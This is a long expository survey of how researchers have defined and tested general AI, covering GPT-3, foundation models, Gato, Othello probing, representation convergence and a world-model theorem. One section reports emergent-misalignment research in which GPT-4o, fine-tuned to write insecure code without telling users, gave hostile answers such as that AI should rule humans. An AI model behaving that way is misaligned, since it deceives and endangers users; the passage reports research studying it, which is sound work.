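| γ | Roughly, how large a share of the language model's texts resemble the task's texts |

As prediction improves, ε shrinks and so does the limit on the task loss. Cutting ε to a quarter halves the second term. The formula may also explain why adding "This movie is" after a review helps. Without it, the most likely next word is something like "The", so words such as "good" have tiny probabilities and need large weights, which increases B.

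The guarantee is weak in practice. Let B be 2 and ε be 0.0005, which is already optimistic. If γ is 0.1, the second term is √0.04 = 0.2. If film reviews are rarer and γ is 0.001, the term is 2, which is higher than the loss of 1 that a classifier would get on a common scale by always outputting zero. The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the model's prediction errors fall on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues point out that real errors are probably spread more evenly.

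Their experiments supported the general idea. They kept a small GPT-2 fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers in its encoding of each sentence from a film review. The classifier was right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent when they fine-tuned the whole model. A classifier that used only the probabilities of 30 or fewer relevant words still reached 82.6 percent. Under the representation-based definition, a general encoding should make it possible for such a simple add-on to be almost enough.

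The account covers only sorting texts into categories, not how a model writes a translation or adds two numbers. It treats the network as a black box, so the theorem cannot explain why one design learns better than another. Saunshi and colleagues could not fully explain why the model's own encoding did better than the features their main theorem covers.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used it to address two problems with fine-tuning. Engineers usually needed thousands of labelled examples for every new task, whereas a person can often manage with an instruction or a couple of demonstrations. A model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could also do well by picking up on its quirks.

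Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. The examples were part of the text the model had to continue, and its weights did not change. The researchers called this in-context learning. Some of the model's scores, as percentages of correct answers, are below.

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
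|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray characters from a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Multiple-choice analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| General-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

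Examples helped GPT-3 most with removing stray characters, an artificial task, and much less with general knowledge, where an example can show the form of an answer but not supply a missing fact. College applicants had averaged 57 percent on the analogy questions. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

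When given several examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers correctly 80 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit sums right. To check for memorised answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was miscalculating more than failing to recall answers. Later models have surpassed all these scores.

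In-context learning changed what researchers could expect of a system under the representation-based definition. Razavian and colleagues had trained a small classifier hₜ for each new task. With GPT-3, a few lines of text that anyone could write replaced this classifier.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the examples in a prompt taught GPT-3 a new task or only helped it identify one it had already practised in its training text. They expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few sentence pairs cannot convey a language. Unscrambling letters is a better candidate for learning from the prompt, because such puzzles are rare on the web and GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples. The difference matters for generality because a model that only identified familiar tasks could do a very large number of them but could not learn new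 ones.

They also doubted that prediction alone would be enough. The objective gives every word equal importance, and a useful assistant might have to take "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". They suggested adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind gave reward a far larger role in the paper *Reward is enough*.

### Foundation models and the dispute over the name

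In their 2021 Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues classed GPT-3 and BERT as foundation models, which they defined as models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The definition requires no particular level of skill and does not mention goals. It is close to the representation-based definition, although it does not limit the resources needed for adaptation. Laws on general-purpose AI later used similar wording.

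*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes how Stanford researchers decided what to call models such as BERT, through several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it left out the need for adaptation. They saw the model as an unfinished base on which others would build finished systems. Other candidates included "generalist model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". Many language systems were built on a few of these models, so an improvement or a defect in one model could affect every system that used it.

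Critics thought the name claimed too much. The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik did not object to the method, since his own group had pioneered fine-tuning ImageNet networks to detect objects. But in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) called language models "castles in the air" because they had no connection to perception or movement. He held that intelligence develops through a body's interaction with the world, and that language models had so far proved powerful only in narrow settings. He used "narrow" much more strictly than Radford and colleagues had two years earlier, since a model that could translate, summarise and answer questions was broad compared with other language software but still narrow compared with a child.

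Marcus and Davis (2021) argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that large language models were too unreliable to build on. Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files correctly practically every time, but they could not rely on GPT-3 in the same way. Given a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis also observed that AI's most visible successes, such as AlphaZero, had used methods specialised for their domains. They wanted a foundation that kept track of the state of the world, stored facts in reusable form and reasoned about causes, which was much the same as what McCarthy had asked for in 1958.

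Bommasani and Liang replied that they had avoided the word "foundational" because they did not believe these models were the foundation of AI. They added that a foundation could be shaky. They told Malik that a foundation model did not have to be a language model. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, had learned from images paired with text.

Much of the dispute came from using one word for two properties, adaptability and reliability. A model can be easy to adapt to a thousand tasks and unreliable at all of them, just as a system can be general without being skilled. The specific examples of failure are also out of date. Marcus and Davis doubted that a foundation model could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because it was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Current models can call other programs to do arithmetic and query databases.

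### Ngo's two routes and Gato

In his 2020 essay *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Richard Ngo, who had earlier criticised Drexler's proposal, distinguished two ways of reaching AGI. Developers could train systems specifically for each of a wide range of tasks, or train a system on some tasks and rely on it to generalise to others with little or no further training.

Ngo compared training systems task by task to electricity, a very general technology that people still had to engineer separately into lamps, motors and telephones. His examples of systems that generalize from other tasks were GPT-2, GPT-3 and human beings, who can do mathematics although their ancestors didn't evolve to do it specifically. He expected task-by-task training to achieve a lot in fields with plenty of data, such as medicine and law. But nobody can let an AI system run thousands of companies for years to learn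 how to be a chief executive, so a system that did this job would have to gain most of its ability from other tasks.

Both routes could satisfy the objective-based definition, but only the second depends on transfer.

In 2022 DeepMind took the first route further than anyone had before, hoping it would lead to the second. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It also learned to caption images and hold simple conversations. They converted all the data into one kind of sequence, with text as numbers standing for word fragments and each joint position or movement as one of 1,024 values. Training worked as in a language model, except that for the control tasks Gato learned to predict the next action of an expert, usually a specialist reinforcement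 learning agent. At test time, the researchers gave Gato the start of a successful demonstration so that it could identify the task.

Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the expert's performance. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size and design on Atari alone, it beat the average human in 44. Training on many tasks therefore lowered performance on Atari, at least at 1.2 billion weights. They chose that size so that Gato could control a robot in real time.

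To measure transfer, DeepMind's researchers left four tasks out of pretraining, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with the same network with different pretraining or none.

| New task | Pretraining on all the data | Pretraining on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
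| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helped, but no more than other tasks in the same world | Helped |
| Boxing on the Atari | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Training on one task mostly helped with another when the two were similar. Learning to caption photographs helped in the 3D world, whose images look fairly natural, but not with the cart or the robot arm, where the agent received no images. Boxing looks unlike almost everything else in the data. Parisotto and colleagues had found the same pattern among Atari games in 2015.

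Results on the real robot were more encouraging. All the stacking examples in Gato's pretraining showed a red block going onto a blue one. In less than three hours, the researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of blue going onto green, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. Gato then stacked blue on green in 60 percent of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Since Gato had already trained on many stacking examples, this is good evidence of transfer between neighbouring tasks but little evidence of transfer between distant ones.

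Gato's internal encodings formed clusters by task, with related tasks near each other. Text and image tasks overlapped, while tasks involving action formed separate clusters, much as the games had in Rusu and colleagues' shared network. One set of weights can thus hold many skills without using them much to support each other. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. Gato was broader than any earlier game-playing agent by the objective-based definition, but its case was considerably weaker under the representation-based one.

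Later researchers combined Ngo's two routes by starting from a model that already had broad knowledge. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built by adapting a pretrained model of language and images to robot manipulation, navigation, video games and software interfaces. In a simulated task of finding and picking up objects, the agent succeeded 83 percent of the time in new places, more often than a specialist trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's data. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several other attempts to handle both screens and robots with one model.

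### Whether language models were already general

In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the models behind products such as ChatGPT already qualified as artificial general intelligence. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow, unreliable and hard to use. Later computers were far better but no more general in kind.

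Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five ways in which language models were general. The models covered almost any topic that people write about online, performed many kinds of task, could in principle handle any kind of input or output, and worked in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave this ability special weight because it extends a model's range from tasks in its training text to any task a user can describe. For example, a user could define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, although no engineer had planned for the request.

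On their account, training on many tasks is not enough for general intelligence, because the system still works only within the tasks its engineers envisaged. Most of what Gato did would therefore count as narrow, even with 604 tasks. Their test is still behavioural, however. They reject any requirement that a general system be built in a particular way, for instance with explicit symbols, and argue that a good enough test should be sufficient. If a system passes but still seems unintelligent, they say, the test needs improving.

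Marcus (2023) rejected the claim within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that human exams cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already accepted much of this, writing that a model able to pass the bar exam was not a qualified lawyer. In the same Scientific American article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities that can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly.

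The essay's position has since gained support. In a *Nature* commentary covered by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues concluded that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas put the argument in terms of the training objective, telling Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that this is not true of people, who can still do mathematics or play chess after losing their language through brain damage. Agüera y Arcas replied that language models do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly. His 2025 book goes further and defines intelligence itself as prediction, according to a summary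 by MIT's Poggio Lab.

Agüera y Arcas's explanation fits the history better than the idea that any sufficiently large dataset would have been enough. Predicting the next frame of Pong could not have taught a network about Australia, because the frames contain nothing about it. Text, unusually, describes almost everything people do, including how they state tasks and carry them out. The same explanation also limits the claim, which the 2023 essay restricts to information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results they can measure. That excludes folding laundry and much of what Malik considered basic.

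Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. Goertzel said that OpenAI's Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

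A behavioural test could detect a failure to meet Bach's demand, even though it may look like the kind of requirement about how a system is built that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject. A system that needs enormous amounts of text will also do worse where little text exists, as in a new branch of science or the unwritten routines of a small firm. How inefficient language models are depends on whether one counts the text used in pretraining. GPT-3 could pick up a word puzzle from a few dozen examples, but only after processing far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. Counting that text seems fair if pretraining corresponds to a person's education, but less fair if pretraining also has to supply the ability to learn, much of which evolution gave people before they read anything.

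## Tests of whether learned representations are general, 2022–2026

Under the representation-based definition, a language model that translates, summarises and adds is general only if one internal encoding supports all three tasks. Researchers cannot tell this from its answers alone, because separate specialist programs could give the same ones. From 2022 they increasingly looked for evidence inside trained networks, beginning with small networks trained on subjects the researchers understood completely.

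### Reading a board position from a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of every disc on the board to tell which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict a legal next move from the list of moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and gave it no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

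On new games, Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games rose only to 0.02 percent.

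Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the state of the board. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. If a probe works on new positions, the internal numbers contain that information. But a powerful probe might work out the answer by itself, so Li and colleagues also tried their probes on a network with random weights.

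The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 percent of squares on Othello-GPT, slightly fewer than the 26.7 percent on the random network. A probe with one additional layer misclassified 1.7 percent on Othello-GPT and about 25 percent on the random network. Othello-GPT had therefore learned an encoding of the board, though apparently a complicated one.

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. To test whether the encoded board affected the network's predictions, Li and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers also draw on unaltered information from earlier moves. The predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that the network used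 the encoding to predict moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could read from the same network whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The original linear probes had failed because they looked for whether a disc was black or white. A disc is black either when it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or when it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white, and a linear probe cannot combine those cases. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

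Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were similar. This is good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce an encoding of whatever generates it. But an encoding of an Othello board is useful only for Othello, so the result is not yet evidence of generality.

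### Features shared across languages

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for encodings shared across languages in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method breaks a network's internal activity into "features", which are patterns that tend to occur when the text involves one recognisable idea. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Other features, specific to each language, determined the language of the answer.

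When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite. The same replacement worked in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

This comes closer to what the representation-based definition requires, since one encoding of "small" serves tasks in several languages, and something the model learns from English text can improve its French. However, the method studies a simplified copy of the network that omits part of the original's activity. Saying the same thing in three languages also involves much more similar tasks than, for example, translating a contract and stacking blocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and much more capable models have replaced it.

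### Whether different models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that different models are learning the same encoding. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea, photographs and texts are both projections of one underlying reality, so models that learn from either should come to represent its statistical structure as they grow larger and better.

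One of their reasons was that far fewer encodings would be good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models trained on more tasks should end up with similar encodings. This resembles Baxter's argument for learning many tasks together.

Comparing two encodings directly is difficult because one model may represent an item with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the numbers do not correspond. Researchers instead compare which items are close together in each model's encoding. Suppose a vision model encodes 1,000 photographs, and a language model that has never processed an image encodes their captions. For each item, the researchers list the ten closest items in each encoding. If the two lists for a beach scene share three items, the scene scores 0.3. The models' alignment is the average score over all 1,000 items. Two unrelated encodings would score about 0.01 by chance.

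Huh and colleagues found that the representations of better language models aligned more closely with those of vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Other measures compare the distances between all pairs of items. Model stitching is a more practical test, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it rigorous. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works.

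In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers calculated it. Larger models can score higher simply because of their size. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 20-layer model with a 30-layer model this way gives 600 chances of a high score, and larger models usually have more layers. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the pairs no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and used the results as a baseline.

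*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare encodings as a whole, but the trend in shared nearest neighbours remained. The encodings of better models increasingly match in which items are closest to each other, but not in how far apart the items are. For instance, two models might both place "coffee" among the nearest neighbours of "tea" but differ on whether "tea" is closer to "coffee" than "violin" is to "cello".

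Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the measures gave different results because they test for different kinds of agreement, some stricter than others. Two encodings with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but the reverse is not true. In their experiments, the training procedure and objective affected which kinds of agreement appeared reliably across independently trained models.

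*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) found that the trend continued in newer language models, provided that the captions were clean and informative. Alignment between vision and language models was still well below that between two models of the same kind.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming that models' representations are becoming similar in some respect, but sees no consensus on what they are converging on. It also notes that part of any similarity may come from the test data instead of the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a pattern inside a network occurs both for horses and for cows seen in the dark, similarity scores cannot be used to tell whether it represents horses alone or both. This critique suggests that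 a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would address how models use their representations in tasks.

The representation-based definition needs the same scrutiny. Similar representations in different models are at most indirect evidence of generality, since two chess engines could have identical representations that were useless for anything except chess.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

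*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could apply its encoding to new tasks. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which made accurate predictions possible. Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force that also applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

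They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, including in systems it had not trained on. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The model's forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from the same data in all five cases.

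Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test. They fine-tune a model on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the world, and examine how it extends each task to new inputs. In Othello, for example, they randomly assign 0 or 1 to each board position. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that bases its answers on positions should give the same answer for every sequence that leads to a given position. It should also be able to give different answers for different positions.

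A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. One without pretraining scored 0.71. For telling different positions apart, the pretrained model scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the other. The pretrained model tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. Pretrained models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often made errors, but their boards still allowed exactly the right moves, so the models had learned as much about the board as their training objective required.

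This is compatible with the earlier probing results, because a probe finds information that a network contains, while Vafa and colleagues measured what a network tends to rely on when it learns something new from a few examples. Pretraining also considerably improved their transformers' accuracy on tasks that depended on the board.

| New task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
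| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Under the representation-based definition, the Othello encoding was thus fairly general within Othello, even though it was not a complete record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force test to three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten of its force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but all three models are now out of date. Some newer systems can state their hypotheses explicitly; GPT-6 Astra, for example, writes symbolic models of unfamiliar games.

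Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The model began training with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it never learned this well. A circular orbit appeared in its encoding as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate the distances needed to calculate forces.

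Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training, to keep small errors from building up when the model predicted many steps ahead. The model then learned orbits well, but still through Kepler's solution. It learned Newton's when they limited it to the last two positions.

Two positions are enough because they give the planet's current speed and direction. If a planet's horizontal position changes from 10.0 to 9.8, it will be 9.6 at the next step unless something pulls on it. To predict the actual position, the model has to calculate the pull. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

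The table shows how accurately a linear probe could read each kind of quantity from the network, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less. Its training objective therefore favoured the encoding that probably transfers less well. For example, a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, but the law of gravity still applies to it. Liu and colleagues did not test such transfer, and all their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, which made the force easier to calculate than in the original experiment. But their results show that accurate prediction alone does not determine which encoding a model learns.

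### Identical pictures from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks with effectively identical outputs. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the site produced slightly altered versions of the chosen networks. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors found recognisable images, including a skull.

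Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, using the same layout but random starting weights. Each network's only input was a position, so they could display each unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures showed irregular patterns that became symmetric only at the final layer.

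Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in both networks. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while in the trained network nearly every change distorted the picture incoherently. They call what the trained network learned a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye, in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

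The two networks score the same under the objective-based definition because they produce the same output for every possible input. The bred network ranks higher under the representation-based definition because it would need fewer changes to draw a different skull.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models may have the same defect. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A model with a single method for adding should get the same total whatever it is counting. They accept that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the defect could still be there, as in the skull, and would matter most where training data are scarce.

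The comparison is weaker evidence against current models than it appears, because the trained network learned only one picture and nothing in its training rewarded an encoding that could also draw others. The bred network descended from many earlier pictures, and people had kept selecting networks whose variations looked interesting. That process is closer to learning many related tasks, as a language model does. The experiment shows that good performance does not guarantee a well-organised encoding, but not how common poorly organised encodings are in models with much more varied training.

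### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an unusual kind of transfer when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The examples discussed only code, but the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. For instance, it recommended dangerous actions or claimed that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

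In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile, so the code itself was not the cause. The models that did become hostile seem to have learned something like "behave as a harmful assistant would", which applies to far more than programming.

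The broad effect of training GPT-4o on code is evidence that coding and conversation share part of their encoding. If the model had consisted of separate programs for the two tasks, training on code could not have changed how it talked about politics. Interference between Atari games also came from shared weights, but it mostly made play worse, whereas the change in GPT-4o had a consistent meaning across subjects. OpenAI researchers later identified features in GPT-4o, including one associated with morally dubious characters, that became more active after this kind of training and could increase or reduce the effect.

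The sharing is only partial. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted whether its answer would become misaligned. They also found that fine-tuning shifted that activity in similar directions for the narrow training examples and the unrelated test questions.

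### A common factor in test scores

Other research uses only models' test scores to look for a counterpart to psychology's g factor. Researchers treat each model as they would a person and use factor analysis to find a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that this became feasible for language models only when there were enough of them to compare.

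In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that models' scores on different tests were positively correlated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in their data on 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 percent for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90 percent for five benchmarks but only 19 models. An earlier analysis of 29 models found several correlated factors, including comprehension and reasoning, so the number of factors depends partly on the tests and the method.

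A common factor in scores does not show that each model uses a shared representation across tasks. For example, three companies with different budgets could each build a switchboard that sends translation, chess and tax questions to three unrelated programs. The scores below are invented.

| Company | Translation | Chess | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 40 | 35 | 42 |
| Medium budget | 60 | 58 | 63 |
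| Large budget | 80 | 83 | 79 |

A single factor, money, explains nearly all the variation in this table, even though the programs have nothing in common internally. Real language models also differ in size, quantity of data and release date, all of which tend to raise every score together. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They also questioned whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills the models have already acquired.

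Factor analysis can also miss an encoding that all the models share, because it detects only what differs between them. If ten models used the same excellent encoding and differed only in a small add-on for each task, and the add-ons varied independently, the scores would show no common factor.

High correlations may also result more from overlap between the tests than from general ability in the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which makes them poor evidence of breadth.

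### The world-model theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer who knows only how an agent acts can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, provided the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that much current research aims to build such models deliberately. Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly, as a model that gives the probability of each possible next state when a particular action is taken in a particular state. An encoding of an Othello board doesn't qualify, because it describes only the current state.

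The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. It also assumes that the agent can observe the state fully and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Finally, the agent must always choose the same action for the same goal and history.

The goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between sequences. The theorem states that

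|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The true probability that an action leads from one state to another |
| P̂ | The observer's estimate of P, based on the agent's choices |
| n | The largest number of steps in a goal for which the agent is competent |
| δ | The agent's failure rate: it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent |

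For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

An agent that does even a tenth as well as the best possible one on sufficiently long goals must contain an accurate model.

The proof uses bets. Suppose a robot is learning to open a sticky door, and each push succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten times, closing it after each success, and have it open at most r times. Or it can raise its right arm, then push the door ten times in the same way and have it open more than r times. The robot must choose an arm before pushing, so its first action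 reveals which result is more likely.

The observer repeats this with different values of r. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65 percent chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, at 62 percent. An optimal robot therefore switches arms between 6 and 7, and the observer can infer from this that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. The observer can do the same for every action in every state and so reconstruct the entire model.

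A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late, but it would fail too often if it were far wrong. If it chose "at most 6", it would succeed 35 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, or about 54 percent as often as an optimal robot, which is too low for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

The theorem does not apply to agents that have only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their first action. To open the door in one step, a robot only has to know that pushing works better than kicking. Pushing is the best choice whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01, so the robot's behaviour doesn't reveal them. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even a rough model from such an agent.

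The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The environment was very small, and nobody could query a language model or a household robot about every possible action in every state.

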